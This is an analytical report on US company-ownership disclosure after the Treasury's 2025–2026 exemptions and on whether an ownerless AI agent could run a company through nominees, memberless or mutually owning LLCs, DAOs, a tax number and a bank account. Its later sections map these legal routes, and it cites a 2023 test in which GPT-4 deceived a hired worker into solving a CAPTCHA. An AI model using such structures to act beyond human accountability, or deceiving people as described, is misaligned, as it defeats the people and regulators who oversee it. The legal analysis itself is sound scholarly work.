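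The company had to report each person's name, date of birth and address, with the number and an image of a passport, driving licence or similar document. It also had to report changes within 30 days. This would have closed the old gap around shelf companies, because a sale changes the owner and the company would have had to report the buyer's details by that deadline.

The Act had 23 exemptions. Most were for businesses that already had a regulator, such as banks, insurers and listed companies. A large operating company was also exempt if it had an office in the United States, more than 20 full-time employees there and more than $5 million in US sales. The Act therefore applied mainly to small companies, including most shell companies and many ordinary businesses such as hairdressers. Another exemption covered inactive companies that had existed since before 2020 and had no assets or foreign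 owners. An old shelf company could qualify until it was sold, when the change of owner ended the exemption.

Anyone who deliberately filed false information or failed to report faced a civil penalty of $500 a day, adjusted for inflation, as well as up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The database was confidential. Federal investigators could search it, state and local police needed a court's permission, and banks needed the customer's consent. Companies certified their own reports, as they did in Britain before it introduced identity checks, but unlike in Britain, journalists and campaign groups could not search the database for implausible entries.

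### A deadline that kept moving

Reporting began on 1 January 2024. Companies that already existed had a year to file, and those formed during 2024 had 90 days.

On 3 December 2024, four weeks before the main deadline, a federal judge in Texas blocked the Act nationwide in *Texas Top Cop Shop*. A second Texas judge issued a similar order on 7 January 2025. The Supreme Court suspended the first order on 23 January, but the second stayed in force until 18 February. FinCEN then extended the deadline to 21 March for most companies. On 2 March the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the Act against US citizens or US companies.

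Many companies had already filed by then. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), the interim rule that implemented the policy change, estimated that companies had incurred about 40% of the expected first-year costs during 2024. If costs were roughly proportional to the number of reports, about 13 million companies had reported.

### Who still has to report

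The interim rule took effect on 26 March 2025. It removed every company formed in the United States from the definition of a reporting company. Foreign companies registered in a state still had to report, but could leave out any owner who was a US person.

FinCEN announced the final rule on 11 August 2026, and it took effect on 14 August. It kept these exemptions and added some smaller ones, such as that foreign companies no longer have to report US company applicants. Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues explain in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* that a newly registered foreign company still has 30 days to file and that the penalties haven't changed. A foreign company whose owners are all American must file a report about itself, but the report names no owners.

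The interim rule's estimate of 20,000 counts only the foreign companies that had not filed during 2024, so the full number covered must be higher. FinCEN expected about 5,000 more to register each year. It also described 20,000 as roughly 0.6% of the original total of 32 million, but the correct share is about 0.06%. Bloomberg Law's *New Treasury Beneficial Ownership Rule Defangs Transparency Law* (2025) gave a lower figure of just under 12,000, which is the average number of companies expected to file a first report each year. On any of these figures, the rule exempts more than 99% of the companies that Congress covered.

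### Two ways into Delaware

Suppose Ana, the engineer in Lisbon, owns 70% of a small Portuguese company that licenses her patent, and Ben, an American, owns the other 30%. In 2024 they decide to do business in Delaware. The Portuguese company could form a wholly owned Delaware LLC, or it could register in Delaware as a foreign company. Either way, an American lawyer in Wilmington files the papers.

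| Stage | Delaware LLC owned by the Portuguese company | Portuguese company registered in Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule, 2024 | Reports Ana, Ben and the lawyer | Reports Ana, Ben and the lawyer |
| Interim rule, March 2025 | Reports nobody | Reports Ana and the lawyer |
| Final rule, August 2026 | Reports nobody | Reports Ana |

The business and its owners are the same in both columns. Under the original rule, the Treasury received the same information whichever structure they chose. Since March 2025, it has received Ana's name only if her foreign company registers directly.

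Few foreign companies do. Willkie, a law firm writing about New York's version of the law, observed that almost all foreign companies with US operations run them through a subsidiary formed in the United States. The rule therefore does not cover the usual way for a foreign owner to do business in the country. Commenters on the interim rule raised the same problem, according to Business Law Today's *What Fresh Hell Can This Be?*.

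### The Treasury's reasons

The Treasury defended the exemption mainly on grounds of cost. FinCEN had estimated that companies would spend $21.7 billion on their first reports, and it expected the exemption to save about $9 billion a year. The first-year figure averages about $680 for each of 32 million companies. A company with simple ownership would need about 90 minutes and spend around $82, so most of the total came from companies with more complicated structures.

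In the final rule, the Treasury conceded that it had been "inadequately appreciative of business burden", as quoted in Venable's *FinCEN Finalizes a "Permanent" Corporate Transparency Act Rule* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the change a victory for common sense and small businesses in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy had also backed the exemption in *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements and Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025).

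The requirement burdened owners, especially those who had done nothing wrong and had to keep track of a deadline while it was litigated in two courts. But the $9 billion figure probably overstates the saving. FinCEN acknowledged that a company might have to collect the same details anyway to open a bank account.

FinCEN also had no comparable figure for what investigators would lose, and said it had not yet been able to do the analysis needed to value the missing information. This is awkward because the Act lets the Treasury exempt a class of companies only after finding that their reports would not serve the public interest and would not be "highly useful" to investigators. The attorney general and the secretary of homeland security must agree in writing, and both did. Yet in its 2022 risk assessments, the Treasury had called the lack of timely ownership information a key weakness. In the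 interim rule, FinCEN attributed the new finding to a reassessment after the change of administration and cited no new evidence that US companies were safer than the Treasury had thought.

Second, the Treasury argued that foreign companies are riskier. FinCEN cited the 2018 report by FATF and the Egmont Group, in which most of the cases with shell companies included a corporation in a foreign jurisdiction. But those cases came from many countries, so a Nevada company in an Argentine case would count as foreign. FinCEN also repeated an earlier warning about corrupt foreign officials and drug traffickers who move money into the United States, but these people can own a Delaware LLC as easily as a Panamanian company.

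The Treasury's best evidence for the rule was that Congress had denied some exemptions, including the one for inactive companies, to any company with a foreign owner, however small the stake. This shows that Congress worried about foreigners, but it also counts against the rule, because Congress's concern extended to American companies with foreign owners, and the Treasury has now exempted all of them. Exempting only US companies owned entirely by Americans would have answered much of the cost argument and still required Ana's LLC to report.

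Transparency International U.S. (2026) said the final rule "entrenches a system of anonymity Congress sought to dismantle". The rule also leaves the United States without a registry of its own companies' owners, so the country would need an alternative to meet FATF's standard. Britain's experience gives the Treasury a better argument than some it used. If nobody checks the entries, honest companies bear most of the cost and a dishonest one can still give a false name. But that is also a reason to check the entries, as Britain has begun to do.

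### Deleting what people filed

Well before the final rule, FinCEN had promised to destroy the data. NFIB, a small-business lobby that had fought the Act, welcomed the promise in *Major Win for Main Street* (September 2025).

KPMG's *CTA Beneficial Ownership Information (BOI) Reporting* (2026) describes how FinCEN plans to go through the database once, use the filed reports to identify US companies and the people connected with them, and post a notice on its website when it has finished. It won't confirm to anyone that their details have been deleted. For individuals, it will look for documents such as a US passport or driving licence. Many foreigners who live in the United States have an American driving licence, so FinCEN may mistake some of them for US persons.

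The Treasury referred in its announcement to deleting information about US persons, but Morrison Foerster describes a wider deletion that also covers information associated with US companies. If that is correct, and they had chosen the LLC, FinCEN would delete Ana's information as well as Ben's, although she is Portuguese and lives in Lisbon. If they had registered the Portuguese company directly, FinCEN would delete the information about Ben and the lawyer but keep Ana's.

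The states that later sued over the rule expect the purge to be complete by February 2027, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026). KPMG found no specific timetable for it. FinCEN did set a cut-off for new filings, 10 February 2027. If a company includes a US person's details in a report after that day, even by accident, FinCEN won't delete them.

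A later administration could bring back reporting with a new rule, which is why Venable finds it curious that FinCEN calls this one permanent. But it could not recover the deleted reports, so it would have to ask millions of companies to file again, and some that filed in 2024 will have closed or changed hands by then.

### The court cases

The earlier lawsuits challenged the Act itself. Business groups argued that Congress had no power to demand this information from companies that states had created. An Alabama court agreed with them in 2024, but in December 2025 the federal appeals court for the region reversed that decision. It held that the Act falls within Congress's power to regulate commerce and does not, on its face, violate the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches.

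More than two dozen Republican attorneys general urged the Supreme Court to take up the issue, arguing that regulating corporations is the states' job (Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review*, 2026). The federal government replied that its new rule might have resolved the challengers' complaint (MLex's *New rule may render Corporate Transparency Act case moot*). MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* reports that the Court declined on 5 October 2026 to hear either of the two pending cases. The refusal leaves the appeals court's ruling in place without deciding whether the Act is constitutional. Attempts in Congress to repeal the Act have failed so far.

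Three weeks later, on 27 October, the attorneys general of a different group of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to enforce the Act, asking a federal court in Oregon to strike down both the interim and the final rule. Singh (2026), in *Trump administration sued over rollback of corporate ownership reporting rules*, described the states as mostly Democratic-led. The states argue that FinCEN has in effect rewritten the Act by exempting nearly everyone it covered.

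The dispute is largely about the last exemption in the Act's list, which allows the Treasury to add "any entity or class of entities". Read alone, those words seem broad enough to permit what the Treasury did. Business Law Today raises the rule of interpretation that general words at the end of a list cover only things like those before them. The other exemptions mostly cover businesses that regulators already know about, or that are too large or too inactive to be likely shells. US companies as a whole don't resemble any of these, and it would be odd for Congress to write 23 careful exemptions if the Treasury could use a 24th to remove most of the law's effect. The narrower reading seems stronger to me, though a court could also decide that Congress intended no limit beyond the required agreement of three cabinet members.

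The states also want the court to halt the deletion while the case continues. They say it would break federal record-keeping rules, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, and the Act requires FinCEN to keep owners' information for at least five years after a company ends. Sidley adds that it is unclear whether the deletion has already started. The lawsuit doesn't change who has to report for now, but if the states win, US companies may have to file again.

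### New York's substitute

A state could collect the information itself, since states create the companies. New York's LLC Transparency Act took effect on 1 January 2026, but it borrowed its definitions from the federal law, so the Treasury's exemption for US companies narrowed New York's law too.

The state legislature had anticipated this and passed a bill in June 2025 to separate the two laws, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 19 December, according to Morgan Lewis' *Governor’s Veto Limits NY LLC Transparency Act to Non-US LLCs* (2026). CMM's *New York LLC Transparency Act* reports her objection that the bill would give New York businesses a duty that federal law did not impose. The same objection applies to any state law that goes further than the federal one. The Republican attorneys general had the opposite complaint, that the federal government was doing the states' work.

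New York's law now covers only LLCs formed abroad with permission to do business in the state. Those that already had permission must file by 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York’s Limited Liability Company Transparency Act* (2025). Foreign LLCs make up 0.04% of all LLCs in the United States, according to *Confirmation Hochul Veto Has Wrecked Key NYS Anti-Money-Laundering Law* (2026) by Reinvent Albany, which had campaigned for the bill. If Ana's Delaware LLC opened an office in Manhattan, it would not have to give her name to New York either.

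## Can a company exist in law with no human behind it?

Companies formed in the United States no longer have to tell the Treasury which humans control them. Shawn Bayern, a law professor in Florida, has argued since 2014 that in some states a company can have no humans in control after its founder sets it up and leaves. His argument depends on the wording of LLC statutes, and no court seems to have ruled on it. An AI agent that only hired a nominee would gain much less, because the law doesn't recognize the agent as a person and the nominee would have no legal duty to obey it.

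### A nominee with nobody to obey

An AI system is not a legal person. Even Bayern (2016) starts from this rule in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*. LoPucki (2018) writes in *Algorithmic Entities* that a program is property, so it cannot own property and therefore cannot be a shareholder. Idaho, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws against AI personhood, the latest in 2026, according to *The Personhood Predicament*, a podcast by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

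Agency law, which governs one person acting for another, leads to the same conclusion. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* explains that under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, both the principal, who gives authority, and the agent, who acts on it, must be persons. A computer program can be neither, and the Restatement treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it. The drafters qualified that description with the words "at present", and Powell would like the law to recognise truly autonomous systems as persons.

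Suppose the resident who serves as Ana's director takes on another company, but the fees and instructions come from an ownerless AI agent, meaning an AI system that acts over time with no person or organisation directing it or responsible for it. He signs the usual three documents.

The nominee director's declaration that he will only follow instructions doesn't legally bind him to the AI agent, because the AI agent is not a legal person. An agency relationship needs two persons, one of whom agrees to act for the other and under the other's control, and a contract needs two parties. If he ignores the AI agent, it can't sue him. The company could sue him for breaching his duties, but he is the person who would normally decide whether it sues.

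The power of attorney has a similar flaw, because a program can't be the company's agent. Orders the program placed might still bind the company, just as an online shop has to honour sales its website accepts. But the law would treat the program as the company's tool, and the director could stop using it at any time. The undated resignation letter might work, since resigning is the nominee's own act. It would leave the company without a director, though, and the shareholders would normally have to appoint the next one.

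Ana's nominee shareholder is the registered owner of her shares, but he holds them on trust. He must use them for her benefit, and she can go to court if he doesn't. A private trust generally needs a beneficiary who can do that. Without one, the trust usually fails and the property goes back to whoever provided it. The AI agent can't have owned the money that paid for the shares, so a court would have to look for the person who did, perhaps the system's developer or the holder of an account it had used. If the court found nobody, the nominee might well keep the shares, although a government might claim them as ownerless property.

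Some jurisdictions allow a trust to serve a purpose instead of a person, usually with someone appointed to enforce it, but the law is unsettled on whether carrying out a program's instructions would count as a valid purpose. Fagan (2026) notes in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that property law can already reassign abandoned things when nobody can trace their owner, but that AI systems that copy themselves and do business independently complicate those rules.

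On most of these views, the nominee is the director, and he may be the owner as well. He would have a director's full duties, and after the Privy Council's ruling on the Bahamian fund he could hardly defend himself by saying that he had obeyed a program. Britain's rule on shadow directors wouldn't make the AI agent responsible, because a shadow director has to be a person, but it might apply to a human who had set the agent up to give the orders. It would also be unclear whom ownership registries should record as the owner. The Nevis regulator's guidance that a nominee director is never the beneficial owner, for example, assumes that there is somebody else behind him.

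LoPucki also warns that nominee shareholders who really controlled a company could shut the algorithm out, and that a nominee might discover what was giving the orders and reveal it. The AI agent could control a nominee only by threatening to stop paying him. That may be enough for routine paperwork, but it is a poor safeguard once the company owns something worth more than the fee.

### Bayern's company without members

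Bayern's proposal avoids the nominee by doing away with the owner. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, imagined software that runs a network of vending machines, pays people in bitcoin to refill them and belongs to no one. An LLC suits this because its members can arrange its internal affairs almost however they like in an operating agreement, a private contract that they don't have to file with the state. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

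1. A human founder forms an LLC and is its only member.
2. The LLC adopts an operating agreement under which it will act as an autonomous system determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC any equipment the system runs on and any intellectual property in it.
4. The founder withdraws, leaving the LLC with no members.

The LLC is the legal person, and the software never becomes one. The LLC's operating agreement gives legal effect to the output of software that the LLC owns. Bayern, Burri and colleagues, in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, call the idea behind this the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle". Business owners already sign agreements that pay them according to formulas no human works out by hand, and a court will enforce the result. Bayern extends this from one payment to everything the company does. The software needn't be intelligent, but a court must be able to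 verify what its output was.

An existing legal person has to form the first LLC, so an ownerless AI agent couldn't do it alone. Once the agent controlled one LLC, that LLC could form others.

### How long can an LLC go without members?

Critics attack the founder's withdrawal because LLC statutes usually require a company to dissolve after its last member leaves. More than twenty states have based their statutes on a model law, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act. By default, it dissolves an LLC after "90 consecutive days during which the company has no members". A period without members has ordinary uses. Bayern gives the example of a family company whose surviving parent dies, leaving the children thirty days to decide whether to take over.

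Bayern argues that an operating agreement can extend the 90-day limit or remove it. The model law lists the rules that an agreement can't change, and the list includes the rules on dissolution by a court but not the 90-day limit. In 2014 he acknowledged that the omission might be an oversight. That now looks less likely, because an official comment to the 2013 revision describes the grounds for dissolution as default rules, except for those involving courts and regulators.

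New York's statute supports Bayern's argument less than he suggests. *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, his short version for general readers, quotes the statute as permitting an LLC with no members for "one hundred eighty days or such other period" as the operating agreement provides. The fuller wording, in an earlier edition on the legal website Justia, contains a condition. The LLC avoids dissolution if, within that period, the last member's legal representative agrees in writing to continue it and to the admission of a new member. The 180 days are therefore time to find a successor. The condition applies "unless otherwise provided in the operating agreement", but that phrase seems more naturally read as letting members give up this chance to continue the LLC than as letting them abolish dissolution.

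Other states are less strict. Virginia allows an LLC to start without members and sets no default deadline for finding one. In Minnesota the 90 days start only after the first member has joined. The model law also lets people register an LLC before it has any members, a choice its drafters made to allow "shelf LLCs". Shelf companies are therefore some of the best evidence that American law can allow a company to have no members, at least until the first one joins.

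Missing the deadline wouldn't end the company at once. Dissolution begins a period of winding up, which can last for years, and until it is over the company can still own property and go to court.

### Two companies that own each other

Another version avoids the time limit. The founder forms two LLCs with operating agreements that defer to the software. Each LLC then becomes a member of the other, and the founder withdraws from both. Each LLC still has one member, and neither member is human.

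Corporate law has long dealt with circular ownership like this, because directors could use it to keep themselves in office. Delaware, for example, doesn't let a corporation's subsidiary vote the shares it holds in its parent. LLC statutes typically have no such rule. LoPucki finds Bayern's reading of the memberless LLC questionable under both the New York statute and the uniform act, but thinks that a pair of this kind is probably possible in all or nearly all US states.

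Bayern also describes companies that have human members but leave them powerless. In one example, an LLC has 1,000 members, chosen largely at random and paid a small sum to join. Any decision needs 990 votes, and the organiser pays 20 members to vote no every time, so none can pass. A court that wanted to forbid companies with no humans in charge would have to decide how to treat companies whose humans can't change anything, and Bayern doubts that it could distinguish the two.

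### Why LoPucki thought governments couldn't stop them

LoPucki accepts that a company can exist with no human behind it but thinks people should not experiment with such companies. Bayern saw little added danger in them, since one willing human can already let software run an ordinary company. LoPucki replies that the human makes a difference, because most people would refuse to do some things and the threat of prison deters them. An algorithm has no such limits unless somebody programs them in, and it can copy itself into a new company within hours.

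LoPucki also extends the argument to corporations, which Bayern had ruled out because they need a board of human directors. Delaware's statute requires a board "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute itself or the corporation's founding certificate. LoPucki registered a Delaware corporation whose certificate stated that it would have no board and that an LLC would manage it. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, a law review article, argues instead that current law requires human managers for corporations and lets other legal persons manage only noncorporate firms. LoPucki's registration doesn't settle the question, because a state official who accepts a form hasn't ruled on whether its contents are lawful.

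Outside the United States, LoPucki looked at one type of company in each of eight jurisdictions. All eight required members or shareholders, which rules out Bayern's memberless version. They differed on whether two companies could own each other and on whether a human had to act for the company:

| Company type | Does the law ban circular ownership? | Required humans |
|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands LLC | No | None |
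| Ras Al Khaimah offshore company | Weakly | None |
| United Kingdom company | Yes | One director |
| Chinese LLC | No | One director and one supervisor |
| German GmbH | No | One director |
| Japanese LLC | No | One representative |
| Indian limited liability partnership | No | Two designated partners |
| Swiss LLC | Yes | One managing director |

These were the rules as LoPucki found them by 2018. Most of these places seemed to require humans so that the authorities had someone to hold accountable, and only Switzerland and China seemed to expect independent judgment from them. That probably understates the duties of British directors, including nominees.

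German scholars have argued about memberless companies since 1915. A GmbH can lose its last member by acquiring or inheriting its own shares. Bayern and colleagues report that, under the prevailing view, such a company can exist only for a transitional period before dissolution. One objection to letting it exist longer is that a company without members has no working body to make decisions. Bayern and colleagues think this objection is much weaker if software can make those decisions.

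The most important part of LoPucki's argument is competition between governments. A company can incorporate anywhere, do business almost anywhere else, and remain subject to the company law of the place that formed it, a rule American courts call the internal affairs doctrine. Governments also earn money from company formation, which brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in 2005. A legislature that banned algorithm-run companies would lose customers to others that didn't, and an existing company could escape the ban by transferring its assets to a new one elsewhere. One permissive jurisdiction might be enough to keep such companies going.

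LoPucki illustrates this with ten jurisdictions, each with a 90% chance of adopting a ban. An algorithm with a company in each could expect one to survive. If the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one company survives is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. But governments often act together. If the same international pressure influenced all ten, a ban in one would make bans in the others more likely, and that chance would fall.

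The history of the trade partly supports LoPucki. Mossack Fonseca moved its bearer-share business to Panama when the British Virgin Islands tightened its rules, but FATF's later ban suggests that competition can delay a reform without preventing it. LoPucki also cited a forecast that gave an earlier version of the US ownership-reporting bill a 1% chance of passing, but Congress later passed the Corporate Transparency Act. Until the Treasury exempted US companies, the Act would have posed a problem for Bayern's company because it would have had no individual in substantial control to report.

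### Would a court accept it?

Bayern's most persistent critic is the lawyer Matthew Scherer. According to Bayern's summary, Scherer's *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) relies heavily on definitions. New York defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so Scherer concludes that "an LLC ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless". He also reads a reference to a manager as "him or her" as a sign that the legislature wanted humans in ultimate control.

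Bayern has good answers to these points. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and the same statute also deals with LLCs that have lost all their members. The body that writes the uniform acts tells its drafters not to put substantive rules in definitions. Companies have also managed other companies for decades under statutes that use the pronouns "him or her".

The broader objection is that a court would find the result absurd, even if the statute's wording allows it. Bayern replies that the question would probably come up late. In his example, a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours find out eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. He asks what legal wrong the neighbours have suffered, and whether the seller should get the house back and also keep the money. He adds that lawyers once regarded the one-person company as a dubious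 loophole but now accept it.

This is a strong argument against undoing the sale, but a weaker one for letting the company continue. A judge could leave every past deal in place and still order the LLC to wind up, sell the house and pay its debts. The neighbours may have no standing to ask for that, but an unpaid creditor might, and Bayern accepts that the state could seek dissolution. It is also unclear who would receive any money left over, since the LLC has no members.

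No court appears to have decided whether a company run by software can exist without human members. The nearest judicial comment comes from *Hellerstein v. Desert Lifestyles*, a 2018 federal case that did not involve AI. The judge had to decide which state an LLC belonged to for federal jurisdiction. *The Memberless LLC And Diversity*, from California Corporate & Securities Law, reports his observation that California's version of the uniform act "does not expressly or impliedly establish a procedure for creating a memberless LLC". The remark counts against Bayern's argument in California, but it concerns how such a company could be created and does not address an agreement that removes the 90-day limit.

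Much of the proposal rests on settled law. One person can form an LLC, an LLC can own software, and one LLC can be a member of another. The text of the uniform act also supports the claim that the 90-day limit is a default rule. But Bayern is predicting that courts would let a company continue permanently without an owner. The drafters provided for gaps between owners and for shelf companies awaiting a buyer, and a judge might refuse to treat a permanent gap the same way. Bayern is also predicting that courts would enforce an agreement that hands every decision to software, although another scholar, Lauren Scholz, has suggested that such open-ended contracts may be too indefinite. Other states normally defer to the law of the state that formed a company, but they have never had to do so for a company with no owner.

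The version with two LLCs seems more likely to hold up in court, because the court wouldn't have to accept a company without members. It would still have to accept that two companies with no human behind them can be each other's only member.

Even a successful company of this kind would depend on some humans. The uniform act requires an LLC to keep an office and a registered agent in the state. If nobody responds to a lawsuit, the company can lose by default, so Bayern suggests keeping a lawyer on retainer. These people wouldn't control the company, but they could stop working for it. The founder may also be personally liable, since an LLC doesn't shield people from claims over their own negligence, including negligence in releasing a dangerous system.

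### Statutes for blockchain organisations

Some legislatures have given software a formal role in running companies. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) reports that several US states had changed their business law to accommodate businesses that operate entirely through computer code. Legislators mostly had in mind decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that pool digital assets and make decisions through programs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls.

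In Wyoming a DAO can be an LLC if its founding articles identify it as a DAO, according to Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025). In 2024 the state added a separate legal form for nonprofit associations, which need at least 100 members. Vermont lets certain LLCs govern themselves "in whole or in part, through blockchain technology". The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country with a large offshore registry, passed a law in 2022 that also lets DAOs form as LLCs.

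These statutes support the part of Bayern's argument about operating agreements. A Vermont court could hardly call it absurd for code to govern an LLC when the state's legislature has approved the practice. The statutes give much less support to the part about the founder's withdrawal, because a DAO is a way for members to act together and the statutes aren't designed to remove those members.

They also bring back people whom DAOs were meant to avoid. MetaLeX's *Wyoming’s Legal DAO-saster*, a critique by lawyers who support the use of blockchain contracts in business, urged Wyoming to reject its DAO bill partly for this reason. It argued that treating DAOs as companies chartered by the state would let "lawyers, registered agents, and secretaries of state" back in as intermediaries.

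An AI agent could take part in a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) more easily than in an ordinary company. DAO members often vote with digital tokens, and the software that counts the votes checks who holds the right cryptographic key, not whether the holder is human. An AI agent with a key could vote in practice, but the law might not count it as a member. Brooklyn Law School's clinic has explored whether an AI system could serve as a DAO's managing member or hold a membership interest. If only a legal person can be a member, the system would need a company to hold that interest for it, and that company would need a member too.

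## Could an AI agent bank and make contracts through a purchased company?

An AI agent with no owner can't lawfully open a company's bank account in the United States without a human, because the bank has to identify at least one individual who controls the company. Making contracts is easier, because software can commit a company to a deal that no human has read, although the company needs people to enforce the deal in court.

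### Buying the company

Knobel, writing in ACAMS Today, imagined an AI agent asked to design the most appealing shoe. The agent decides that selling the shoes would be a good test of the design, and it might buy a shelf company to do so. Suppose the person who gave it the task then loses interest, so nobody directs the agent or answers for it. It has earned some cryptocurrency, and it finds an LLC that a provider in Ohio registered in 2023 and has never used.

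An AI agent isn't a legal person and can't own anything, so someone else has to buy the LLC. For example, a man called Carl might agree to buy it for a monthly fee, become its only member and its manager, and promise to do what the agent tells him. The promise wouldn't legally bind him, so he could keep the company and ignore the agent. The provider might not ask for his passport, since many American providers in the experiment by Findley and colleagues asked for no identification. If it did ask, it would do so only at the sale. Buying the LLC wouldn't make Carl liable for its debts, but he could be liable for his own wrongdoing as its manager.

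Ohio requires little paperwork about who is in charge of an LLC. The Ohio Revised Code's *Articles of organization* (2021) requires "one or more persons" to sign the document that creates the company. A statutory agent, Ohio's name for a registered agent, must also accept the appointment in writing. The document doesn't have to name the members or managers, so it needn't change when Carl arrives. A version of the state's form published by the Ohio Secretary of State (2019) also has the signer certify that they have the authority to sign. The company must have a statutory agent for as long as it exists.

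Some other countries would require more from Carl at this point, such as the identity check in Britain or written consent to be a director in Australia.

### The tax number

According to the International Trade Administration's *Banking Checklist* (2025), US government guidance for foreign businesses, a business usually forms the company first, then gets an Employer Identification Number (EIN), and then goes to a bank. The company applies to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for the EIN, its federal tax number, on Form SS-4.

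The applicant must name a "responsible party". BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post by a firm that sells blockchain infrastructure, describes this as a natural person who has their own taxpayer number and exercises ultimate effective control over the company. The AI agent is not a natural person. Carl is, and he has a taxpayer number, but whether he has ultimate effective control is debatable if the agent makes every decision. The best argument that he does is that he can overrule the agent or cut off its access at any time, though this argument is weaker if he never checks what the agent is doing.

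A company normally keeps the same EIN for life, but it must tell the IRS within 60 days if its responsible party changes. If the Ohio provider had already obtained an EIN for the LLC, Carl would have to replace the provider's person as the responsible party.

Being the responsible party doesn't make Carl liable for what the company owes, although he could be prosecuted for signing a false application. The more immediate cost of owning the LLC is the yearly income tax. By default, federal tax law disregards an LLC with one member, and its income goes on that member's personal return (Arvanaghi, 2026, *Business Banking Account for an LLC*). If the agent makes a $40,000 profit on shoes, Carl owes income tax on $40,000, even if the agent has left all of it in the company's account.

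### The bank account

Since May 2018, federally regulated banks and several other kinds of financial firm have had to follow a customer due diligence rule on companies. It is set out in eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*. When a company opens an account, the bank must identify:

- each individual who owns 25% or more of the company, directly or indirectly;
- one individual with significant responsibility to control, manage or direct it, such as a chief executive or managing member.

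FinCEN's *CDD Rule FAQs* explain that a bank should end up with between one and five names, because it must identify one person who runs the company and any owners with at least 25%, of whom there can be no more than four. Ana's patent company, in which nobody held more than 24%, would have had no owner to report, but a bank would still have needed the name of somebody who ran it. Bayern's company without members would have no owner to report either, and a bank that followed the rule would have to turn it away unless it had hired a human manager.

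The bank collects each person's name, date of birth, address and social security number (or, for a foreigner, a passport number or similar), then verifies their identity. An individual acting for the company must also certify that the information is accurate to the best of their knowledge. The bank must keep the identifying details for five years after the account closes.

FinCEN, which wrote the rule, doesn't accept "nominees" or "straw men" as beneficial owners. But the bank mainly has to check that Carl is who he says he is. It may rely on the company's statement of who owns it, unless the bank knows something that reasonably casts doubt on it.

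Carl owns all of the LLC and manages it, so on paper he is the right answer to both questions. But if he only passes on the agent's instructions, he looks like the straw man FinCEN wants to exclude, and there is no human behind him to name instead. The rule also covers people who own a company indirectly "through any contract, arrangement, understanding, relationship or otherwise". This might include the agent's original user if that person were still entitled to the profits, but in this example nobody is. If Carl explained all this, a bank could reasonably refuse the account. If he knowingly gave false information, he could face prosecution. Either way, investigators could use the bank's records to find a person to question.

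Some banks require more paperwork from older LLCs. Chase requires LLCs registered more than a year ago to prove that they are still active, for example with a certificate of good standing. Buyers who pay for an old registration date may therefore have to supply more paperwork than the founder of a new company.

### How often must a bank ask?

Banks used to have to identify a company's owners every time it opened another account, even if they already knew the company well. On 13 February 2026 FinCEN issued an order relaxing this. A bank now has to do it only in three situations:

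- when the company opens its first account with that bank;
- when the bank learns of facts that reasonably call the earlier information into question;
- when the bank's own risk-based procedures require it.

Flashner writes in *FinCEN Eases Beneficial Ownership Verification Requirements* that banks had wanted this change since the rule took effect, but they can still ask every time.

After Carl opened his first account, the bank might not ask him about ownership again for years. A second bank would have to do its own ownership check or rely on the first bank's under a contract that meets FinCEN's conditions. If Carl sold the LLC and the first bank found out, it would have good reason to doubt its old information and ask again.

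The Treasury's decision to exempt US companies from the Corporate Transparency Act left the bank's duty in place. The Act directs FinCEN to revise the due diligence rule (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026), but FinCEN doesn't seem to have done so yet. NASCUS's *Treasury and FinCEN Proposed Rules, Comment Letters, and Summaries*, which runs to September 2026, lists the February order but no replacement for the rule. In April, FinCEN proposed wider changes to banks' anti-money-laundering programmes that would still require banks to carry out due diligence on existing customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*.

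These rules depend on a bank being able to tell whether it is dealing with a real person. Knobel wants banks to make their checks "AI-proof", but there is little published evidence on how well the checks work against AI agents. The test he cites, from March 2023, is weak evidence of how a current AI agent would fare against a bank's identity check. In that test, GPT-4 hired a human worker and deceived the worker into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. AI models are far more capable now, and a bank has to establish who a customer is, while a CAPTCHA tests only whether a visitor is human.

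### Who owned Manfred's company?

On 1 May 2026, ClawBank, a project that builds financial services for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a US company. JBizNews identified the company as Aineko LLC, registered in Ohio, and reported ClawBank's statement that nobody had directly instructed Manfred to form it. Griffin (2026), in *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account*, reported that Manfred also had an EIN, a crypto wallet and a federally insured bank account. Claw Times quoted Justice Conder, the developer behind ClawBank, as saying that to the company's knowledge no AI agent had done this before.

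BlockEden.xyz wrote that no human signed the founding documents. That claim is hard to reconcile with Ohio's rule that one or more persons must sign the articles. A "person" could be a company, but a company needs somebody to act for it. Software may well have filled in and submitted the forms, but if no legal person adopted what it submitted, the filing may have been defective.

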